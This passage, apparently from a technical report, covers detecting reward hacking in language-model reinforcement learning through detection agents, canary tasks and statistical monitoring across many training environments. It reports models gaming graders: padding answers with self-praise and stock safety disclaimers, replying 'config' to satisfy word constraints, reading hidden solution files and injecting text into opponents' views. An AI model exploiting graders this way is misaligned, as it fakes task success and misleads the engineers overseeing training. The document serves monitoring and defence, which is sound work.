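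The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in good answers than in others during the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer (a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer. If 10% of good answers and 18% of the others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.18 ÷ 0.82) = 0.51.

Within each dataset, the model exploited biases with higher odds ratios sooner. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, even before the bonus has much effect. With only three runs per dataset, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. Lyu and colleagues' work on exposure suggests that a rare feature would take longer to spread regardless of its ratio, which may be why self-praise started late.

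The size of the bonus also affected timing. Lowering its weight from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the onset for favoured words on HealthBench from step 91 to step 133, and raising it to 1.0 brought the onset forward to step 70. The format exploit grew slowly at every weight, probably because the model found the format hard to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Slow growth makes an onset harder to date, which explains the wide range of 142 steps.

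Exploiting the bias also made the model less capable. Its score on HealthBench's own test fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias, but rose to 47.4 after training without a bias.

### How well an agent can read the logs

The detection agent is a language model with tools for reading rollouts, computing statistics and recording hypotheses. It receives the step, prompt, response, training score and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus. A laboratory without an audit grader would have the same information.

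When the agent ran on Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the format run. Four estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had total errors of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. Its lowest total, 198, was with the same Qwen model, so the specialised workflow seems to have helped. Simpler monitors that read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps missed the hacking entirely in three runs.

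The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than at explaining it. For example, it described the tone exploit as padding with commentary, so an engineer would still have to read the responses. The evaluation also used only the six runs with hacking, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. Each bias applied to every prompt in its run, whereas if only one environment out of 200 is exploited, an agent that samples from a mixed batch might never open a rollout from it. Running the agent on each environment separately would be one remedy. At about $0.05 per run, 200 environments with logs of similar size would cost about $10.

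### Canary tasks

A canary task contains a deliberate flaw and a program that records when a model exploits it, so it can detect a known kind of cheating without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes a general way to build such tasks. The researchers wrapped text-based games in a simulated file system with commands for listing, reading and writing files, then planted opportunities to cheat. Because the wrapper handles every action, it can flag an exploit by a fixed rule.

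In single-player games, a hidden file contains the solution, or the game's source code has a bug that makes winning easier. In Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the bug lets the model place a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games. For some of these models, the table shows how often a run of three consecutive games included each exploit.

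| Model | Hidden solution | Planted bug | Reading instructions | Inserting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| glm-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| gemma-4-31b-it | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

A laboratory that used only the hidden-solution canary would have concluded that gpt-5.4 did not cheat. Canaries detect only the exploits they were built for. A rising canary rate is good evidence that a model has become more willing to use that kind of exploit, but a flat rate provides little evidence about other kinds, and would not have revealed a judge that accepts a lone brace.

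A flag does not always mean deliberate cheating. The wrapper flags a model whenever it reads the hidden solution, even if it was only exploring the files, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Plotting the win rate in unflagged games shows whether the model's ability to win without exploits is also changing.

The researchers used these environments to test finished models and left their use in training to future work. During a run, it is probably safest to test saved versions of the model on the canaries and not train on the results. Rewarding exploits on canaries would teach the model to cheat, while penalising them might teach it to avoid exploits only in tasks that look like canaries. Each test should also give the model several attempts, because in ten-game sessions of Wordle, models often played several games before they first read the hidden solution. After that, they almost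 always read it again.

### Tracing an alarm to its source

An alarm may come from a canary, a wider gap, or a behaviour count that rises across the whole run. Engineers can use the saved rows to work backwards from it:

1. Date the change. Measure the behaviour at widely spaced checkpoints, find the interval in which it rises, and then examine that interval closely.
2. Rank the strata by how much they contribute to the change.
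3. In the updates just before and during the rise, find the rollouts with high training scores, low audit scores and large positive advantages.
4. Read those rollouts beside earlier attempts at the same prompts, and identify what changed.
5. Write a search pattern for the behaviour and run it over every saved rollout, including those from other environments and earlier steps.

The first step prevents a common error. In a development test of the CHERRL detection agent with another model, the agent mostly compared the beginning of a run with its end. It correctly reported hacking but dated the onset to step 631, while the reference onset was step 116. Searching the batches around step 631 would have found many exploits but missed the early ones that led to the later hacking.

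For the second step, if each stratum's share of the batch stays the same, its contribution is:

contribution = share of rollouts × change in gap

Suppose the gap for the whole run widens by 0.005, and the bug-fixing environment from the ranked table supplies 0.5% of the rollouts. If the gap in that environment widens by 0.92, it contributes 0.005 × 0.92 = 0.0046, or 92% of the total. A canary alarm can't be split by environment this way, so engineers would look for environments whose reward or gap jumped at about the same time. They could start with sudden runs of success on tasks that no model had solved before. *LegoEnv*, for example, included 220 environments that its teacher model had failed in all eight attempts.

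The search in the last step may find the behaviour in many environments, but only some of them may have rewarded it. OpenAI's goblins, for example, also appeared in responses that the Nerdy reward never scored. For each environment, engineers should compare how often the behaviour occurs with how often it receives a positive advantage. The likely source is an environment where the behaviour earned reward before it became common elsewhere. To test this, they could restart training from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, leave out the suspected environment, and see whether the behaviour returns. One restart would not be conclusive, because random differences between runs could change when the behaviour appears.

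## The statistical cost of splitting metrics

Separate curves make an exploit in one environment much easier to detect. But each curve averages fewer prompts, and every extra curve adds a chance of a false alarm. The illustrative run shows how these effects compare. It has 200 environments and 512 prompts per step, and an exploit raises one environment's pass rate from 0.2 to 1.0.

### What splitting gains

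The exploit raises mean reward over the whole batch by 0.004. The standard error of that mean is 0.0155, so the curve moves by 0.26 standard errors. The exploited environment supplies an average of 2.56 prompts per step. With the same standard deviation between prompts, s = 0.35, the standard error of its own mean is 0.35 ÷ √2.56 = 0.219. This is 14 times the standard error of the batch mean, but the environment's mean reward rises by 0.8, which is 200 times the rise in the batch mean. The environment's own curve therefore moves by 0.8 ÷ 0.219 = 3.7 standard errors in a single step.

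For a stratum that supplies a share w of n prompts and whose mean reward rises by D, the shift in standard errors is:

- Whole batch: wD√n ÷ s
- Stratum alone: D√(wn) ÷ s

Dividing one by the other gives a gain of 1 ÷ √w, whatever the size of the exploit or the batch. The gain is 14 when the stratum is 0.5% of the batch, 4.5 when it is 5%, and only 1.4 when it is half. The formula assumes that prompts vary as much inside the stratum as elsewhere and that rewards elsewhere stay the same.

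### The price of watching 200 curves

If engineers accept a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, the alarm threshold for one curve is 2.33 standard errors above its normal level. If they used this threshold on 200 independent curves, at least one would cross it by chance in 87% of checks. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of curves, which leaves 0.005% for each curve and raises the threshold to 3.89 standard errors.

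With a shift of 3.7 standard errors, the exploited environment has about a 41% chance of crossing the higher threshold in one step, and about a 90% chance if engineers average two steps. The batch curve would cross its lower threshold only 1.9% of the time, barely more often than it would without an exploit.

The difference is larger for a weaker exploit. Suppose the pass rate in one environment rises by only 0.1. To detect the rise with 80% probability, engineers need to average over this many steps:

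steps = ((threshold + 0.84) × noise per step ÷ shift)²

The 0.84 is the margin that raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%.

- Separate curves: ((3.89 + 0.84) × 0.219 ÷ 0.1)² = about 107 steps
- Whole batch: ((2.33 + 0.84) × 0.01547 ÷ 0.0005)² = about 9,600 steps

Without the Bonferroni correction, the separate curve would need 48 steps. The correction roughly doubles the wait, but splitting the data shortens it by a factor of 200. Both results assume that engineers know the earlier pass rate exactly. If they estimate it from an earlier window of the same length, each window has to be twice as long.

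Adding more strata raises the threshold only slightly, from 4.11 for 500 curves to 4.42 for 2,000, so engineers can also split by judge, prompt source and difficulty. But they have to count every curve they look at, including the unremarkable ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies its corrections across all the comparisons a user runs, not only those the user reports.

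### Two or three prompts per step

These calculations assume that an average is normally distributed. That is reasonable when averaging over the roughly 274 prompts that an environment supplies in 107 steps, but not over the two or three it supplies in a single step.

Suppose an environment has a pass rate of 0.2 and a step contains three of its prompts, with one rollout each. All three pass by chance 0.8% of the time. Under the normal approximation, this result is 3.46 standard errors above the mean and has a probability of 0.027%, which is 30 times too low. With 200 such environments, one or two would pass everything by chance per step on average. Under an exact calculation, seven passes in a row are needed to reach the Bonferroni level of 0.005%, which takes about three steps.

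Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation are also unreliable when an evaluation has few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes or fails every question, this interval has zero width, as if the accuracy were certain.

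Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. After three passes out of three, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 40% to 99%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, starts at 29%, but they consider it wider than necessary in practice.

All of these intervals assume that passes and failures are independent. If each of the three prompts has 16 rollouts, engineers cannot treat the rollouts as 48 independent observations.

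### Why 16 rollouts count as about two

Rollouts on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together because some prompts are harder than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is zero if knowing one rollout's result is no help in predicting another's, and one if all the rollouts on a prompt always agree. With m rollouts per prompt, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent rollouts by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

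design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 16 rollouts per prompt and a correlation ρ of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. The 16 rollouts are equivalent to 16 ÷ 8.5 = 1.9 independent ones, and a batch of 8,192 is equivalent to about 960. More rollouts per prompt would barely help, since 64 are equivalent to only 1.97 independent ones and the limit is 1 ÷ ρ = 2. Sampling more prompts is better for monitoring, although a training algorithm may need large groups for other reasons.

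*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of related questions counts as one observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, while each score counts as a separate observation if they are uncorrelated.

Ignoring the correlation can cause many false alarms. If engineers treat 8,192 rollouts as independent, they calculate a standard error of 0.0055 for the batch mean when the true value is 0.0155. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of checks then gives them in about 20%. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. It also cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters. One environment in the example takes about 20 steps to supply 50 prompts.

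Prompts from the same template or code repository can also be correlated. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on two benchmarks. Among mathematics problems that differed only in details such as names and numbers, the correlation within a template was about 0.74. Among bug-fixing tasks from the same repository, it was typically 0.034. With ten prompts from each of ten sources, the 100 prompts provide about as much information as 13 independent prompts at the higher correlation and 77 at the lower one.

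Qiu found that real scores varied between draws of 100 mathematics problems with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

To correct for this, engineers need an estimate of ρ from outside the small sample they are checking. When all 40 bug-fixing tasks came from one repository, a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories never produced an interval containing the true score, because it had only one repository to draw from. Widening the intervals with a correlation estimated from earlier results brought coverage back to 94% or 95% on those tasks. A laboratory could similarly estimate ρ from earlier steps of the same run, though the value may change as the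 model learns.

### Testing at every step

Engineers test every curve at every step, so the number of tests grows throughout a run. With 200 curves and the 3.89 threshold, they should expect about ten false alarms over 1,000 steps. A Bonferroni correction for all 200,000 tests would raise the threshold to 5.33. But a rise of 0.1 moves the environment's curve by only 0.46 standard errors at any one step, so it would rarely cross either threshold unless engineers combined evidence from many steps.

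A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, combines that evidence without a fixed window. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give its update as:

W = max(0, previous W + ln(f₁ ÷ f₀))

Here f₁ is the probability density of the new observation if the change has happened, and f₀ is its density if it has not. Observations that favour a change raise W and others lower it. Because W cannot fall below zero, a long normal period does not delay a later alarm. An alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold b, and the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^b steps.

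For normally distributed data, each step adds d × (z − d/2) to W, where d is the shift of interest and z is the latest deviation from the baseline mean, both in standard errors. After the change, W rises by an average of d²/2 per step, so the delay is roughly b ÷ (d²/2).

Running 200 charts requires a higher threshold b on each. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove a bound that covers this case in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. Setting b to ln(200 × 10,000) = 14.5 on every chart keeps the average wait for a false alarm at 10,000 steps or more. For a single chart, ln(10,000) = 9.2 is enough. The table gives the approximate delays.

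| Rise in one environment | One chart of the batch mean | 200 separate charts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 275 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.1 | 17,600 steps | 139 steps |

Standard settings designed for one chart would produce too many false alarms across many charts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes a common setting that gives a false alarm every 465 observations on average. With 200 independent charts, this setting would give a false alarm about every two steps.

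These charts test whether a curve has changed, but legitimate learning also changes most of the curves in a training run. A CUSUM of raw reward would eventually raise an alarm in almost every environment, and no threshold can solve this problem. Engineers could instead chart the gap between the training grader's scores and an audit grader's, which legitimate learning should leave roughly unchanged. If audits are too expensive, they could chart reward relative to its recent trend, but a slow exploit would become part of that trend and could go undetected.

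### False alarms and false discoveries

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. When engineers expect to investigate several environments anyway, they may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each environment, which is the probability of a rise at least that large if nothing has changed.
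2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × (target rate) ÷ (number of environments).
4. Flag the k environments with the smallest p-values.

With 200 environments and a target of 1%, the threshold is 3.89 standard errors if only one environment stands out, the same as with Bonferroni. It falls to 3.29 if ten stand out and 3.09 if twenty do. The procedure therefore helps find all the environments affected by a faulty shared judge, but has no advantage over Bonferroni when the model exploits only one.

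Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that false discovery rates are hard to use with continuous monitoring. Suppose nothing has changed, and engineers wait for the first alarm before investigating. Any chart with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one, and every environment it flags will be a false discovery. The false discovery rate at that moment is 100%, even if the average wait was 10,000 steps.

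Engineers divide the error rate by the expected length of monitoring. For a 1,000-step run with an error budget of 5%, this allows 0.005% per step. Each environment's evidence is e^W, and engineers can flag r environments only if the evidence for each is at least 4,000,000 ÷ r. W must therefore be at least 15.2 to flag one environment, or at least 12.9 in each environment to flag ten.

Laboratories also add, repair and remove environments during a run. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) gives procedures that control the false discovery rate while the set of monitored streams changes.

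### What audits cost

Suppose auditors check 1,000 rollouts from different prompts, chosen at random, and find no hacks. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n cases use 3 ÷ n as the upper 95% limit on its rate. By the same rule, the upper 95% limit on the overall hacking rate is 0.3%. But if one environment supplies 0.5% of the rollouts, the model could hack in 60% of that environment's rollouts without exceeding the overall limit.

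If the auditors divide the 1,000 checks equally, each of the 200 environments gets five. The rule of three applies only to samples larger than 30, so they need the exact formula:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five clean rollouts limit an environment's hacking rate to only 45%. The table shows what tighter limits cost if each check takes five minutes.

| Clean checks per environment | Upper limit for that environment | Checks for 200 environments | Hours of work |
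|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 59 | 5% | 11,800 | 983 |
| 299 | 1% | 59,800 | 4,983 |

Each limit has 95% confidence for one environment. To have 95% confidence in all 200 limits at once, the auditors would have to raise the limit after five clean checks from 45% to 81%. They also should not average the separate limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. Averaging 200 limits of 45% would give an overall limit of 45%, although pooling the same 1,000 clean checks gives a limit of 0.3%.

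Finding an established exploit takes far fewer checks than ruling out a rare one. If the model cheats in half of an environment's rollouts, a sample of five will include at least one hack 97% of the time. If it cheats in 10%, the chance falls to 41%. The five rollouts should come from different prompts, because if rollouts from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, five of them are worth fewer than two independent checks.

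The simple monitors in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* read 48 responses per run. In the 200-environment example, a random sample of that size would have only a 21% chance of including any rollouts from the exploited environment.

### Coarser strata and longer windows

Engineers can reduce the noise by combining similar environments. Suppose they group the 200 environments into 20 families of ten. Each family's curve averages ten times as many prompts, and the Bonferroni threshold falls to 3.29. The table shows how many steps engineers need for an 80% chance of at least one correct alarm when pass rates rise by 0.1.

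| Where pass rates rise | 200 environments | 20 families | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 107 | 817 | 9,600 |
| All ten in one family | 39 | 8 | 96 |
| All 200 environments | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Grouping helps when the exploit affects most of a group, as it might if the families share a judge or a codebase, but it slows detection when the exploit affects only one member. The plain batch average is best when every environment changes in the same direction. In this example, it detects the exploit faster than separate curves once about 18 environments have the same rise.

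Averaging over a longer window reduces noise without combining environments. A window four times as long halves the noise, provided the pass rate stays about the same. If an exploit starts halfway through the window, the average shows only half of its effect. For the full exploit in the example, a moving average over 100 steps would cross the threshold after about 11 steps, compared with one or two for a very short window. Longer windows also include more of the improvement from honest learning. Each length is best for a different kind of change, so engineers could run several at once and raise the threshold slightly to allow for the extra tests.

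### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines each environment's own average with the average of all of them. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend it as an alternative to stricter thresholds. Instead of widening the interval around each estimate, a multilevel model moves the estimates towards one another. In its simplest form, the estimated change in an environment is:

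estimate = k × (its own change) + (1 − k) × (average change)

k = τ² ÷ (τ² + noise²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across environments. An environment with many prompts has little noise, so k is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to that environment's own data. If there are few prompts, the estimate moves most of the way to the average. Gelman and colleagues note that the method is especially useful when the true differences between groups are small, because large observed differences are then mostly noise.

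Suppose τ is 0.05, the average change is zero, and engineers compare two windows of 50 steps. For an ordinary environment, the noise in the change is 0.044 and k is 0.57. For one with a tenth as many prompts, the noise is 0.138 and k is 0.12. A chance rise of 0.3 in the small environment shrinks to about 0.03, so engineers avoid a false alarm.

However, if an exploit raises the small environment's pass rate by 0.8, partial pooling shrinks the estimated rise to 0.09. A legitimate rise of 0.2 in an ordinary environment shrinks only to 0.11, so it ranks above the exploit. This happens because the formula assumes that the true changes follow a bell curve, under which a rise of 0.8 is practically impossible. A model that allows for occasional extreme changes would shrink the exploit's estimate less. When all environments have the same number of prompts, partial pooling shrinks every estimate by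 the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

### Targeted sampling

Engineers can also concentrate their audits on suspicious environments. With 1,000 checks, they could give two to every environment and 60 more to each of the ten whose reward has risen most. If all the checks in one of those ten are clean, the upper limit on its hacking rate is about 5%. For an environment outside the ten, two clean checks give an upper limit of 78%, so this method relies on exploits visibly raising reward. An estimate of the overall hacking rate from this audit must weight each environment by its share of the batch, because the audit oversamples the suspicious ones.

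Halme and Koivunen review rules for choosing which streams to sample when observing all of them would take too many resources. One simple rule samples a stream until its CUSUM reaches the alarm threshold, but moves to another stream if the CUSUM falls to zero first. Another samples the streams with the highest values, and adds a small amount to the value of each unobserved stream at every step so that none goes unchecked for long. These rules work best for changes that persist, as a rewarded exploit usually does.

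Collecting the extra rollouts separately from training is safer. If engineers raised a suspicious environment's share of the training batch to measure it better, they would also give any exploit there more reward.

### Detecting a change in a few environments out of many

Other methods combine evidence from all the environments but give more weight to those that stand out. In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2013), each stream's contribution is:

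ln(1 − p + p × exp(U² ÷ 2))

U is the stream's rise since a possible starting time, in standard errors, with falls counted as zero, and p is the assumed fraction of affected streams. The method adds the streams' contributions and uses the starting time with the largest total. With p = 0.1, a stream one standard error above normal contributes 0.06, compared with 0.5 in an unweighted sum. A stream five standard errors above normal contributes 10.2, compared with 12.5. The formula therefore removes most of the noise from unaffected streams and keeps most of the strong evidence.

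Xie and Siegmund compared this mixture with simpler methods in simulations of 100 streams. They set the thresholds to give a false alarm about every 5,000 steps and shifted each affected stream by one standard error per step. The table shows the average delay in steps.

| Streams affected | Strongest single stream | Mixture with p = 0.1 | Unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 52.3 |
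| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Watching the strongest stream works best when only one has changed, while adding up all the evidence works best when half have. The mixture always performs close to the best method, so it is a good choice when engineers do not know how widely an exploit works. They could also run two mixtures, one with a small p and one with a large p, which reduced the delay from 27.1 steps to 22.9 when 2 of 400 streams changed. The simulations assume independent, normally distributed data with a known baseline. They also assume that all affected streams change at the same time, which would not hold for an exploit that spreads gradually from one environment to others.

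Higher criticism is useful when several environments look slightly unusual but none is convincing alone. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it from an example by the statistician John Tukey, in which a researcher is proud of finding 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. For n tests and a significance level α, the statistic is:

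√n × (fraction significant − α) ÷ √(α × (1 − α))

If 8 of 200 environments are significant at the 1% level, when chance would produce two on average, the standardized excess is √200 × (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ √(0.01 × 0.99) = 4.3. Donoho and Jin calculate this excess at many significance levels and take the largest value, which requires a higher alarm threshold than a single level would.

In Donoho and Jin's theory, higher criticism has the advantage when the number of tests with a real effect, out of n, is between about the fourth root of n and √n. For 200 environments, that is about 4 to 14. Below √n, a sum over all the tests barely reflects the effect. Below the fourth root, looking at the largest result is already as good as any other method. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same dividing lines for a related problem in regression. Both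 results describe what happens as the number of tests becomes very large, so they are only a rough guide for 200 environments. Donoho and Jin used a million tests in their simulation.

Higher criticism offers little when only one environment is exploited. To avoid erratic false alarms, Donoho and Jin recommend a version that ignores how far any p-value falls below 1 ÷ n, so one extreme environment counts as only one more small p-value. The method also does not identify which environments changed. Its usual threshold assumes independent tests, but environments in a training run share one model, so a single update can raise many curves at once and trigger an alarm when the model has only learned something useful.

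## Exploits that cut across environment labels

An exploit can affect a few prompts in every environment instead of most prompts in one. This can happen when the flaw is in something the environments share, such as the code that extracts answers, the template for the judge's instructions or a common kind of rubric item. An exploit that appears only on hard prompts could also be spread across environments, since most of them contain some hard prompts. The affected prompts then form a hidden stratum that splitting the metrics by environment does not reveal.

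### Two percent of every environment

Suppose 2% of the prompts in each of 200 environments are multiple-choice questions, and shared code extracts the answers (all numbers are illustrative). The code accepts any response that lists every option. The model learns to do this, and its pass rate on those prompts rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The table assumes 512 prompts per step and a standard deviation between prompts of 0.35, as in the earlier examples.

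| Curve | Rise in mean reward | Noise per step | Rise ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 0.016 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
| One environment | 0.016 | 0.219 | 0.07 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | 0.8 | 0.109 | 7.3 |

Mean reward rises by the same amount in every environment as in the whole batch, but each environment's curve is 14 times noisier, so splitting by environment makes the exploit harder to detect. With the alarm thresholds from the earlier calculations, it takes about ten steps to reach an 80% chance of an alarm on the batch mean, and about 410 steps to reach the same chance of an alarm on at least one of the 200 separate curves. Ranking the environments does not help either, because they have all changed equally.

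Audits can mislead in the same way. If auditors check five rollouts from each environment, they will find about 20 exploits among the 1,000, all from the multiple-choice prompts that make up only 2% of the batch. Comparing answer formats would reveal this pattern immediately. But there is a 54% chance that at least one environment will have two or more exploits by luck, and an engineer might waste time investigating it.

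If the training system records the answer format, engineers can check it along with every other label. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 groups, plus 1,125 groups that combine two attributes. Monitoring all of them raises the alarm threshold to about 4.3 standard errors, still well below the 7.3 in the example. In OpenAI's goblin case, the relevant label was the system prompt. The search is much harder when nobody has recorded the relevant attribute.

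### Individual rubric criteria

When a judge scores answers against a rubric, an exploit may work on one kind of criterion that appears in many prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered satisfied as the reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. The table shows how often answers satisfied each kind before and after training on medical questions with the stronger judge.

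| Criterion | Share of rubric weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids certain content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
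| All criteria | 100% | 29.2% | 42.7% |

Safety disclaimers account for 8.4% of the weight but about 22% of the total gain. A stock sentence advising the reader to see a doctor can satisfy a disclaimer criterion on almost any medical question. Some of these disclaimers were probably appropriate, so their large share of the gain does not prove exploitation, but it helps identify which answers to read first. A single reward curve for medicine would show only the overall rise of 13.5 points.

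Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for patterns in the judges' mistakes. Across four runs, they collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and all three judges on the audit panel rejected it. They grouped the cases as follows:

1. A language model read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had made the mistake. Its instructions prohibited any mention of the topic.
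2. The researchers clustered these sentences and defined a set of failure types from the clusters.
3. A smaller language model assigned each case to one of the types, or to "other".

In 36.0% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Separate curves for medicine and science would therefore show the number of mistakes but not this shared mix of types.

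Prohibiting any mention of the topic probably made it easier to find patterns that cross domains, but it may also have made the cases look more alike than they were. The percentages are shares of the mistakes, not error rates. If 60% of all criteria had several parts, for example, and those criteria accounted for 36% of the mistakes, they would have a lower error rate than average. The study ran each configuration only once, although exploitation grew similarly in two larger models trained on the medical questions with the weaker judge.

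### Constraints in instruction following

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The grader checks only the constraints, so a model can earn full reward without answering the request. After training, a model that was told to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times replied only "config" and passed.

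The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. They measured how often the models met the constraints on IFBench, a benchmark of such prompts, and had a language model rate how well each response answered the request on a scale of 1 to 10. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

The original models performed worst on prompts with constraints on individual words. Training increased constraint satisfaction most on these prompts, but it also reduced quality the most and made responses much shorter. An environment label such as "instruction following" would group these prompts with others where the exploit did less harm.

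A constraint can make a good answer harder to write, which might explain some of the loss. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so it had been able to satisfy them and still give a better answer. On prompts where the model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in public Olmo 3 models. In all three pairs they compared, the model met more constraints after reinforcement learning but gave worse answers. A steadily rising reward curve for instruction following, like the one in *Olmo 3*, is therefore weak evidence that the answers are improving. The training also included other tasks, so the comparison does not show that the constraint grader caused the decline.

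One useful warning sign that requires no judge is the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to a response when given the request without the constraints. For the smallest model, this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during training, as the responses became less like ordinary answers to the request. Unusual constraints can also make a good response improbable, so a low value is a reason to read the response, not proof of an exploit.

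The measure is risky as a reward. When the researchers added a bonus that grew with this probability, the model wrote long, repetitive responses, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their method, CALIF, gives a fixed bonus only when the log-probability lies between two reference values from the original model. Across the five configurations, it raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59.

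### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The idea of a hidden stratum comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used the term hidden stratification for datasets with unrecognised subgroups that affect a model's performance. For instance, a "lung cancer" label covers several kinds of tumour that differ in appearance and clinical consequences.

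Their clearest example was a model that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.87 overall, which matched published results. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without.

A chest drain is the usual treatment for pneumothorax, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but 80% of the positive cases in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly reflected performance on treated patients. The dataset did not record which patients had drains. A radiologist noticed the pattern while looking through the model's mistakes, then labeled the drains in the test images to measure it.

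The same problem affected a model for detecting hip fractures, despite its almost perfect AUC of 0.994. The model missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can label more attributes in advance, but they may leave out the one that matters. Auditors can look for patterns in the errors, but they may overlook a rare one. An algorithm can find groups automatically if the data it uses separates them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always align with the information readily available to developers.

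### Clustering internal representations

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple automatic search that grouped test images into two to five clusters by the model's internal features, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, the method failed to separate images with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

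Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed this approach into a method called GEORGE. It finds groups in four steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary labels, such as "blond" and "not blond".
2. Record the features from the model's second-to-last layer for every example, and compress them into fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples within each label, choosing the number of clusters by how well they separate.
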